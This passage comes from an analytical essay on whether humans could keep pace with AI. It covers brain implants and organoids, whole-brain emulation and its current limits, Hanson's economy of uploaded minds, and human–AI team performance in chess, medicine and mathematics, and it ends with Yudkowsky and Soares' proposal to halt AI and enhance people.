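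He suggested having the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was forming, so that the brain could organise itself around them. He proposed trying this in animals, and didn't expect quick success. The idea cleverly avoids the format problem, since nobody would need to decode the brain's format if the brain learned to use the device by itself. There is some evidence that young brains are flexible enough. In experiments published in 2000, neuroscientists rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets grew up to respond to light as something they saw.

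But a child with such an implant would need as long to grow up as a child with edited genes, and would reach adulthood with hardware designed decades earlier. The child also could not consent. An extra sense might not help either, since the existing senses already supply far more information than people can use. The device would have to take part in the thinking itself, and the ferret results don't show whether it could.

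### Adding brain tissue instead

If the brain limits how well people can keep up with AI, one answer is to make it larger. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares three ways of extending a brain: a machine interface, brain organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells), and both together.

In the model, AI's ability grows exponentially, while a natural brain has a fixed processing capacity, *H*. People want to keep their identity and make their own decisions, so they adopt only as much enhancement as they need to compete. They need none until AI exceeds *H*, and then any of the three methods is enough. Later, the interface alone reaches a limit that tissue does not.

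That limit comes from an assumption about consent. Kitamura holds that whatever processing makes a person's consent valid must happen in that person's own brain. The machine can do other work, but the brain still has to handle the information, *I*, that passes between them, and it cannot handle more than its capacity. If *g* is the amount of processing for consent that the pair can manage, and *g* rises with both quantities, then

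*g*(*H*, *I*) ≤ *g*(*H*, *H*).

The right-hand side does not depend on the machine, so however powerful the machine becomes, its owner can genuinely agree to only so much. Extra brain tissue increases *H*, which raises the limit, but Kitamura assumes that adding more tissue also poses a greater threat to the person's identity. He therefore favours combining extra tissue with an interface, which needs less tissue for the same total capacity, and concludes that interfaces alone are not enough beyond a certain point.

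The conclusion follows almost directly from treating the tissue as part of the person and the machine as a tool. Under the extended mind thesis, the machine could count as part of the person too, which would remove the limit. But the model still describes a real danger, because a person whose machine proposed thousands of decisions a minute could keep approving them, at one bit each, long after losing any idea of what the decisions meant.

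A more serious problem with Kitamura's preferred solution is that it assumes tissue can grow without limit, although tissue needs blood, oxygen and space. He also leaves the speed of technical progress to future research. If AI doubled its ability every year, then ten years after it matched a human brain, a person would need about a thousand times the brain's capacity to keep up. Using tissue for even a tenth of that would take about a hundred brains' worth. The combination would only postpone the threat to identity, because the tissue would have to keep growing as long as AI improved. The original brain would soon be a tiny part of the whole, and it would be hard to say that the person who first had the operation had kept up with AI.

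## Could uploaded human minds compete with AI?

Uploaded people could in principle compete with AI, because they would be software too. They could copy themselves, move to faster hardware and undo a bad change, which people with edited genes, implants or extra brain tissue could not. But nobody has yet emulated even a fruit fly, so AI will probably be far ahead by the time anyone runs a human upload. An upload might also need a thousand times as much hardware as an AI doing the same work.

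### Why Koene thinks people should upload

The neuroscientist Randal Koene argues in a chapter of Eden and colleagues' 2012 volume that competition and selection operate everywhere, so in the long run the most influential minds will be those that can adapt to any environment. A mind that can run only on a human brain is poorly equipped to do this. Koene considers brain emulation the most conservative way to free it from the brain, because engineers would copy the small parts of an existing mind without having to understand how the whole works.

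Koene doubts that people could rely on a friendly superintelligence to look after them. An AI is useful because it learns, and he argues that a mind that keeps learning will not keep a fixed goal. He would rather rely on a balance of power like the one among people today, where nobody can dominate everyone because others of similar intelligence push back. This balance protects only those who can take part in it. He writes that people who do not upload are "effectively choosing not to be as competitive".

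Uploading would give people AI's advantages of speed and easy copying. With enough computers, one experienced engineer could become a thousand. However, the balance of power among people today depends partly on each person having only one brain. Uploads could make as many copies of themselves as they could afford to run, so whoever owned the most computers might dominate the rest.

Koene particularly values the access that emulation would give researchers. They could change part of an emulated mind, briefly compare it with the original, and undo the change if it did harm. This would answer much of Nourbakhsh's objection to editing one's own genes, since an upload would always have a last working version. But researchers who could change any neuron would still need to know which ones to change. Koene takes seriously his colleague Suzanne Gildert's suggestion that minds capable of surviving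 may be rare, which would make most modifications dangerous. If uploads are conscious, discarding a failed version might also amount to killing someone.

In their introduction, Eden and colleagues say Koene accepts that uploaded minds may hold values humans find alien, because intelligence brings autonomy. He hopes human values will still matter to them, since they will begin as copies of us. His own argument against friendly AI seems to weaken this hope, because if an upload learned and edited itself, its values could drift too. Starting from a human mind should still help at first. Koene expects early uploads to be fairly predictable, and less prone to runaway self-improvement than an AI designed for it.

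### Five steps from brain to software

Making an upload would involve the following steps:

1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. They cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope.
3. AI software traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. People correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring map is a connectome.
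4. Researchers infer how strongly each connection acts and how each neuron responds, partly from recordings of living brains.
5. Engineers run the result on a computer and connect it to a real or virtual body.

The first step is the furthest along. In 2018 the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize for preserving a whole pig brain so well that its synapses remained visible under an electron microscope. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on the other steps. The table combines its findings with neuron counts for the mouse (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*) and the fly (ilSoftware.it, *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*).

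| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Over 166,000, including the nerve cord | 70 million | About 80 billion |
| Share of the brain mapped down to synapses | All of it | 0.2 per cent | 0.00007 per cent |
| Neurons recorded at once in a living brain | Tens of thousands | About 1 million | Small local samples from patients |
| Most complete model | Whole brain, with simplified neurons | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring | Human-sized network, without any real person's wiring |

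Fly brain mapping has advanced quickly. Scientists completed the wiring map of a female fly's brain in 2024 and published one of a male's brain and nerve cord in September 2026. The male map is the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

Mammal brains are much harder to map. Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that this took more than 150 scientists seven years and required 25,000 slices. Researchers have also scanned about a cubic millimetre of human brain, but they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

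The mapped volume would have to double nine times to cover a mouse brain and about twenty times to cover a human one. Even if it doubled every year from 2025, the first map of a whole human brain would not be ready until about 2045.

Cost is another obstacle. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome but about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion and those of a human $8 trillion, though mammalian neurons could cost more because they are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. The images of one human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes before compression. AI has already made tracing much cheaper and could reduce these costs further. Unlike gene editing, uploading would not require waiting for a child to grow up.

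The fourth step may be the hardest because technicians have to record a brain's activity while it is alive, whereas they can take as long as they need to scan preserved tissue. Nobody has recorded the individual signals of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then using those rules to infer the activity they cannot measure in larger brains. A human upload would depend on the rules holding across species, and nobody can yet reliably infer activity from structure even in small animals.

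Computing power is a smaller problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed as much, an emulated human brain would need 1.2 to 2.4 million gigabytes, roughly the memory of 4,000 to 8,000 of the best AI chips of 2025. Large AI data centres have more chips than that. Running the emulation faster than a brain would be harder, because the chips would have to exchange signals faster, and the connections between them are already a bottleneck.

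### A wiring map is not yet an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which also produces those outputs for the same internal reasons. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or know that it did not.

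A connectome, the map of a brain's wiring, is not enough on its own to emulate that brain. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, models based on it reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, but nobody has simulated the worm faithfully.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and looked for food, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activated sensory neurons in a model of the fly's brain, and the model then ran for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software read the activity of a few hand-picked output neurons and turned it into commands such as "go forward" or "groom". Controllers that other researchers had already trained then moved the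 virtual fly's body to carry out these commands.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A three-line script that told the body to groom if dusty, feed if near sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. In its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems more cautiously described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

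A lifelike walk proves little about a simulated brain. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk, although worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests checking whether randomly wired neurons could do the same. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepts that its fly is "not a full blown copy".

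The male fly map prompted another round of demonstrations that autumn, in which hobbyists connected simulated fly neurons to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations he could examine did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track, made little use of what it saw and could not play others.

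A better test would be to silence the same neurons in a living fly and in its emulation and see whether both change in the same way. Carboncopies, a foundation that Koene co-founded, has called for agreed standards of success before anyone claims another upload. Those standards may soon be needed, because Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. To use a real mouse's wiring, Eon would need a map about 500 times the size of the one that took seven years.

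### Do neurons and synapses contain enough?

Even a perfect wiring map might leave out much of what makes a brain work. Dennis Bray, a biologist at Cambridge, argues in the 2012 volume that the chemistry inside cells matters too. A single synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, which cells constantly replace. Hormones and small RNA molecules alter how neurons behave, and the tiny spines that carry many synapses can change shape within minutes. Living cells can also process information chemically, without electrical signals. Bray suspects researchers concentrate on electricity partly because it is easy to measure.

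Bray's main example is an IBM simulation from 2009 with a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, comparable to a cat's brain. It produced waves of activity but could not smell food or tell up from down, so he considered it "less effective than an electric kettle". He also recalls a man with the nerve disease ALS who attended a talk on reverse engineering the brain and asked why scientists could not cure him if they understood these neurons so well.

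Koene replies that copying a system is easier than repairing it. Engineers can design a computer chip, but they replace a faulty one because repairing it would take different and more difficult tools. He also argues that an emulation needs to include only what affects how a neuron turns inputs into outputs, not every molecule. If some RNA molecules switch neurons between two behaviours, for example, the emulation could represent the switch with a single bit. He argues that an emulation that reproduced every neuron's inputs and outputs would reproduce everything the neurons are responsible for, including humour and self-respect.

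Koene is right about repair, and the IBM simulation is weak evidence against emulation because it did not copy any particular cat. His claim about inputs and outputs is also plausible, but only if it covers everything a neuron might do over a lifetime. Learning changes a neuron's responses, and chemistry controls many of those changes. If an upload matched a person perfectly at the moment of the scan but got these changes wrong, it might soon be unable to form memories, or slowly turn into someone else.

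Koene's later work emphasizes this chemistry more. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of the brain's network in terms of ion concentrations, the number of receptors and the chemical tags that alter proteins. Electron microscopes show very little of this. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under a light microscope, can also label particular proteins. Bray's objection therefore means that researchers may need to measure much more, but it doesn't show that emulation is impossible. Experiments on small animals could show how much of this chemistry matters.

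### Hanson's economy of copies

In a 1994 essay, "If Uploads Come First", and later in *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson considered what would happen if engineers solved all these problems. An "em" is an emulated person. His main prediction is that cheap copying would push wages down towards the cost of running a mind.

Suppose an accountant earns $80,000 a year, and a computer can run an equally good em for $10,000. An employer can save money by hiring the em at $70,000. Someone else then offers another copy for $60,000, and this continues until wages barely cover the hardware and electricity. Wages would still fall if most people refused to be copied, as long as a few excellent workers agreed. Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than about a thousand people. Only limits on copying, enforced almost everywhere, would keep wages high.

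Hanson does not think uploaded minds, which he calls "ems", would be miserable. They would work long hours, but they would never have to be hungry or ill, and pleasant virtual surroundings would cost little. Ordinary humans would lose their jobs but could live well on investments in an economy that might double every month or so. That growth would help only people who already owned assets, and only while ems respected their property.

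An em economy would be a human victory if winning means that the most capable minds descend from people. It would be a strange victory, since nearly everyone alive would have retired while copies of a few hundred strangers ran the world. The copies would also keep competing with each other, so Bostrom's fear that uploads would give up whatever did not make them more productive would apply to them. An em economy would be much better for people in general if it shared its wealth and copied only those who freely agreed.

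Hanson's 1994 paper, "If Uploads Come First", is conditional on uploads arriving before AI. If AI came first, uploads would have to compete with it on price. A trillion-parameter AI model, stored at one byte per parameter, fills the memory of about four of the chips mentioned above, while a simplified human brain would need 4,000 to 8,000. At a dollar per chip per hour, the upload would cost at least $4,000 an hour to run. Wages would fall towards the cost of running the AI, and would be too low to pay for the upload's hardware.

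Engineers could narrow the gap by rewriting an uploaded mind to suit its new hardware, which Koene calls "compilation". But he says nobody knows enough about the mind to do this, and that knowledge would probably help AI developers too. Until then, uploads would need savings, a subsidy or work that customers wanted a former human to do.

### Brain research may help AI first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that research intended to produce uploads might produce a new kind of AI instead. Uploading requires copying nearly everything about one person's brain, but an AI developer might need only one discovery, such as the rule by which synapses change when a person learns. The developer could use that discovery without copying anyone's memories or values. The result could be a powerful machine that thought partly like a brain but had none of the values people have.

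*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that funding research on uploading could do more harm than good. A finished upload could be very helpful, because it might make itself more intelligent and prevent an AI disaster. But solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would be "quite bad", and a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

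A little knowledge of the brain has already helped to produce AI, long before it could produce an upload. Bray describes how artificial neural networks grew out of simple mathematical models of nerve cells in the 1940s and the idea that synapses strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active. Engineers then improved the networks with less and less reference to real brains, and today's AI systems descend from them.

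The danger from further brain research is probably smaller than it seemed in 2014. AI now advances quickly without much help from neuroscience, and neuroscience currently benefits more from AI, which traces neurons for brain mappers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But discovering how children learn to talk from so little data could make AI much more capable.

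Some researchers hope that AI with a brain-like design would be easier to align. Such AI might be easier for people to understand, but its design would not guarantee good values, since some humans have been extremely cruel.

### Would the upload be the same person?

An upload could compete successfully with AI without saving the person whose brain was scanned. Suppose a future scanner left the brain unharmed. The upload would wake with all the person's memories, but the original would still be in the scanner, no better able to keep up with AI than before, so it would be natural to call the upload someone else. If the scanner destroyed the brain instead, the upload would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see how killing the original could turn a copy into that person.

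Chalmers thinks the safest way to upload a mind is gradually. Tiny devices would replace a small part of the brain at a time, perhaps 1 per cent a month, while the person went on living normally. He is reasonably confident that the person would survive the process, since no single step seems to end one life and begin another. On his functionalist view of the mind, nothing important would have to be lost as the neurons were replaced.

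The philosopher Susan Schneider is more doubtful, arguing in *Artificial You* (2019) that a person cannot simply be a pattern of information, because a pattern, unlike a person, can exist in two places at once. It is also unknown whether computer chips can support consciousness. Schneider proposes testing this by replacing the parts of a brain responsible for conscious experience with chips, one at a time, and asking the patient whether anything has gone missing. The answer might not settle much, because chips that perfectly reproduced the old neurons' signals would make the patient say that everything felt normal, whether or not it did.

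Brain mappers are also not working towards gradual uploading. Their methods require a dead, sliced brain, and nobody has built a device that could replace individual neurons throughout a living one. The first human uploads will therefore probably come from the kind of procedure Chalmers trusts less. Someone who doubted they would survive it might still want an upload to carry on their work, but if they were right, they would not be keeping up with AI themselves.

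## Do people working with AI outperform AI alone?

People can use AI as a tool today without edited genes, an implant or an upload, and they usually do better than people without AI. But in experiments that also test the AI by itself, human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. People have added most where they were still better than the AI. They will probably add less as AI improves, though they may still have good reasons to stay in charge of it.

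In *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1996) claimed that "IA > AI", meaning that at any given level of technology, a mind and a machine together can beat a machine that imitates a mind. When a computer beat the world chess champion, Brooks wanted to see the champion play it again with a powerful chess tool of his own, and he said he would bet on the champion.

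If Brooks was right, people could stay ahead without changing their brains, because every improvement in machines would improve the team too. One argument for his claim is that a player with a chess program can always copy its move, so the team should never do worse than the program, and it will do better whenever the player spots a mistake. But the player has to be able to tell the program's mistakes from their own.

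### Two amateurs and three computers

Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but Vinge asked how much work had gone into helping a person use that power to play better than the program alone. He thought admitting such teams could help research on intelligence amplification as much as admitting computers had helped AI research.

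In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue as world champion, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each player used a computer during the games. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that the computers guarded against tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The match did not test Brooks's claim, because neither man faced a computer playing alone. It does suggest, from only six games, that computer assistance can narrow the gap between players.

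In 2005 the website Playchess held a better test, a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers and four chess programs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they competed against. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent could expect to score about one point in 300 games.

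Kasparov credited their skill in "coaching" the computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

### How the advantage shrank

Within a year the human contribution was harder to see. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that a team running Hydra won the 2006 event. Vasik Rajlich came second with the help of Rybka, a program he had written, and Rybka came third playing unassisted. The organisers then planned to give players more time so that people could play "a more constructive role".

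By June 2007, about half of the participants were leaving their engines to play automatically. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that one of these engines, running on 32 processors, came first in the qualifying event, and that five of the ten qualifiers were engines alone. Engines alone thus qualified at about the same rate as the other entrants, so there is little sign that human help made a difference, though some entrants had much better hardware than others. However, Rajlich's team won the final later that month.

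Tournament results also depend on luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger program from 2013 to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines in the same years. Freestyle players accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the judging program's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the engines when Regan measured the size of the mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair to the teams because many of the engines had more time to calculate, but it still shows no large human contribution. In 2017 an engine called Zor won a freestyle tournament outright, and the best human–computer team came third. Mind Matters' *Can Big Data Beat the Humans Who Compile It?* cites Zor's win as evidence against Brooks.

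Correspondence chess gives people a better chance of outperforming AI alone, because they have days to think about each move and may consult any engine. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how this used to help players. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn ending. Jon Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning ending that was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

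Neural network engines have since made such wins very rare. Edwards became the 32nd world correspondence champion with only two wins in the final. One came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other came from an opponent's withdrawal, according to a commenter on the LessWrong discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*. Nickel (2025) writes in *Not all draws are the same* that around 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are draws.

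People may still contribute even though so many games end in draws. In the same final, Edwards spent dozens of moves forcing an opponent to advance one pawn, a plan he thought no computer would find, but the game was still drawn. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, and once engines come close to it, even a good human idea may not change the result. Research has no such limit on how much a good idea can improve the outcome. Another commenter suggests a direct test, in which a champion with a full set of engines would play an ordinary engine run by a novice. Without such a test, nobody can say exactly how much the best players still contribute.

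Freestyle players often had to choose between chess programs that gave conflicting advice, and machines have started to take over that job too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten chess programs trained for different strategies and switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero alone. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built simulated teams from a very strong engine and a program that imitates human players. These teams had a high potential to outplay either member, so even a much weaker partner can still contribute. But a network trained without chess expertise was better than an expert at recognising when to use which partner.

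### Testing the person, the AI and the team

To find out whether people add anything, researchers have to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. A team that beats the person alone shows human augmentation, and one that also beats the AI alone shows human–AI synergy, which Brooks predicted. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviews 84 recent groups of chess studies and warns that evidence for augmentation does not establish synergy.

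*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It expressed each result as an effect size, *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive number means that the team did better.

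| Comparison | *g* | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
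| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for the future, and one set of experiments shows the reason for them. People worked on different tasks through the same interface, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent, which was better than either alone. In nearly all the experiments in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

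Some simple arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose the AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases. The person corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes, but also overrules a fraction *w* of its right answers and gets them wrong. The team's accuracy is then

*a* + *c*·(1 − *a*) − *w*·*a*,

and it beats the AI only if

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If an AI is right 73 per cent of the time, a person who corrects half of its mistakes can wrongly overrule up to 18 per cent of its right answers and still do better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about half a per cent. As the AI became more accurate, people would have to overrule it far more selectively, and its remaining mistakes would likely be the hardest to spot.

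One way around this is to divide the task so that the person and the AI don't both make the same decision. Creative tasks may have gone better because a person can supply the ideas and a machine does the routine filling-in well. But that result rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Only three of the experiments divided the task in advance, and their average result was slightly positive but too uncertain to show a benefit.

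### Newer AI, much the same result

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI built for particular tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Across 420 papers, teams of people and AI again beat people working alone, with a *g* of 0.53. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, teams trailed whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the gap to 0.20.

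Teams that divided the work between people and AI had better results, which supports giving each a separate job. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as a hypothesis to test further. Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, compared with 451 that measured people alone, so most research on working with AI cannot show whether the people were needed.

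The analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review takes time, so many of the models tested were well behind those of late 2026. Teams could do better with newer models. But since teams in the earlier analysis did worst where the AI was stronger, better models could just as easily widen the gap unless people also find better ways to work with them.

Doctors working with AI can do worse at diagnosis than AI alone. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, though with training they might have learned to use it better.

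### What happens when one comparison is missing

Two large medical studies of 2026 each left out one of the three measurements. In January, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

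This is strong evidence that radiologists should use AI, and a hospital that must have a doctor sign off on every scan may need no further evidence. But the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone. The AI might have missed cancers that the radiologists caught, or the radiologists might have overruled it when it was right.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compares the company's diagnostic system with a group of generalist physicians. The system and the physicians worked separately through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

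The study doesn't show how well physicians would do with the system. By the formula above, they would improve on an AI that was right 83 per cent of the time only if the share of its mistakes they corrected was more than about five times the share of its right answers they changed to wrong ones. That could be difficult for doctors who solve about a third of such cases on their own. But a doctor seeing a real patient can notice things that a simulated case leaves out, such as signs that the patient is hiding something. Specialists might also do better than generalists on cases in their own field.

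### When the machine has the ideas

In some areas of mathematics, people now openly credit AI with the most creative part of the work. In November 2026, for example, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to do this using random choices, but had spent decades looking for a method that needed none.

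According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result. Nobody recorded what the model would have produced without them, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the model seems to have needed very little help with the main ideas.

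People still contribute by verifying and simplifying proofs. A proof that nobody can follow is hard to build on, and a wrong proof is worse than none. But machines can acquire both abilities. Software can already check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, and a language model can look for a shorter argument. So a team may not always need human members who mainly check and explain proofs.

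People also decide what the work is for, which accuracy scores don't measure. A screening programme has to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, and skill in reading scans doesn't determine how many healthy women it should call back to find one more tumour. The people who live with the consequences may reasonably want to make this decision themselves, or leave it to someone they can question and dismiss, even if an AI could predict what most people would choose, or choose more wisely than they would. Vaccaro and colleagues recognise this when they say that augmentation is a useful measure where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or where an AI's values differ from ours.

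Keeping a person in charge for these reasons can be worthwhile even if it reduces accuracy somewhat, but it does not make that person more capable. Someone who gives a taxi driver an address controls where the car goes without becoming a better driver. The passenger's control also depends on being able to recognise a wrong turn, so judgement is harder to separate from ability than goals are.

### Has someone who only approves been amplified?

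Freestyle chess shows the difference between directing a machine and being present while it works. Cramton and Stephen decided which positions their computers should examine, and achieved far more than they could have alone. By 2007 the automatic engines were causing technical problems, and the organisers considered making participants enter every move by hand. This would have kept participants at their computers, but they could have followed the rule by typing in whatever the engine chose, without contributing anything to the chess.

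Vinge wanted to avoid such an arrangement. He thought existing decision-support systems might be too "oracular", handing down answers for people to accept, and wanted users to guide the program as well. Approving results can provide very little guidance. Someone who approves 99 of every 100 proposals supplies an average of about 0.08 bits of information per decision. This figure indicates how little of the thinking the person is doing, but it is a poor measure of their importance, because the one refusal might prevent a disaster.

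People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, and the slowdown has probably gone. The misjudgement is more worrying, because someone who merely approves an AI's work could feel as capable as someone who directs it.

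*AutoAnalysis* is a borderline case. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, going through more than 15,000 records. Vaccaro and colleagues set the rules in advance and checked 30 papers at each stage. Their 2024 analysis had covered 74 papers, so the agents clearly extended what three people could do. The three took full responsibility for the conclusions, but they would not have noticed most errors in the papers they did not check, and they acknowledge that larger, independent audits are needed.

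Khanna, Putterman and Song not only approved the proof but also simplified it. They had to understand it to do that, so they learned something new, which others can learn from them. AI made them more capable, much as a brilliant teacher would. But people who learn from AI this way are learning what it has already worked out, at the speed a human can learn, and by then it may be several problems ahead.

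## Could human enhancement be made to come first?

Enhanced people could arrive before superintelligent machines only if governments held AI back for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any enhancement could keep pace with unrestrained AI, so they want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They think one of the best uses of the time would be to produce people intelligent enough to make superintelligence safe.

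### Halt AI, then enhance people

Yudkowsky and Soares mention the idea in chapter 13 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and explain it on the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?* They think that alignment is solvable but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Alchemists had the same weakness when they wrongly believed that they knew how to turn lead into gold, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence, unlike their mistakes, might wipe out humanity.

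The two hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves and would stop expecting ideas to work just because they sounded clever. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it, so a few people can already get a hard theory right without first learning from repeated failures.

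Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best scientists can't would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposals. Enhanced people would at least start with ordinary human brains and emotions. They would not have to become superintelligent, only clever enough to design a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares still see a risk that enhanced people would seize power, so they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in a carefully designed institution.

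Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers could not build an aligned superintelligence within six years, ahead of companies building unaligned ones. The plan therefore depends on the halt, which might let the researchers succeed by giving them years or decades to work without a rival. They would then need to be good enough to solve one problem, which is a much lower standard than matching machines that keep improving. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who dislike enhancement can still support the halt, and that humanity should try other approaches too.

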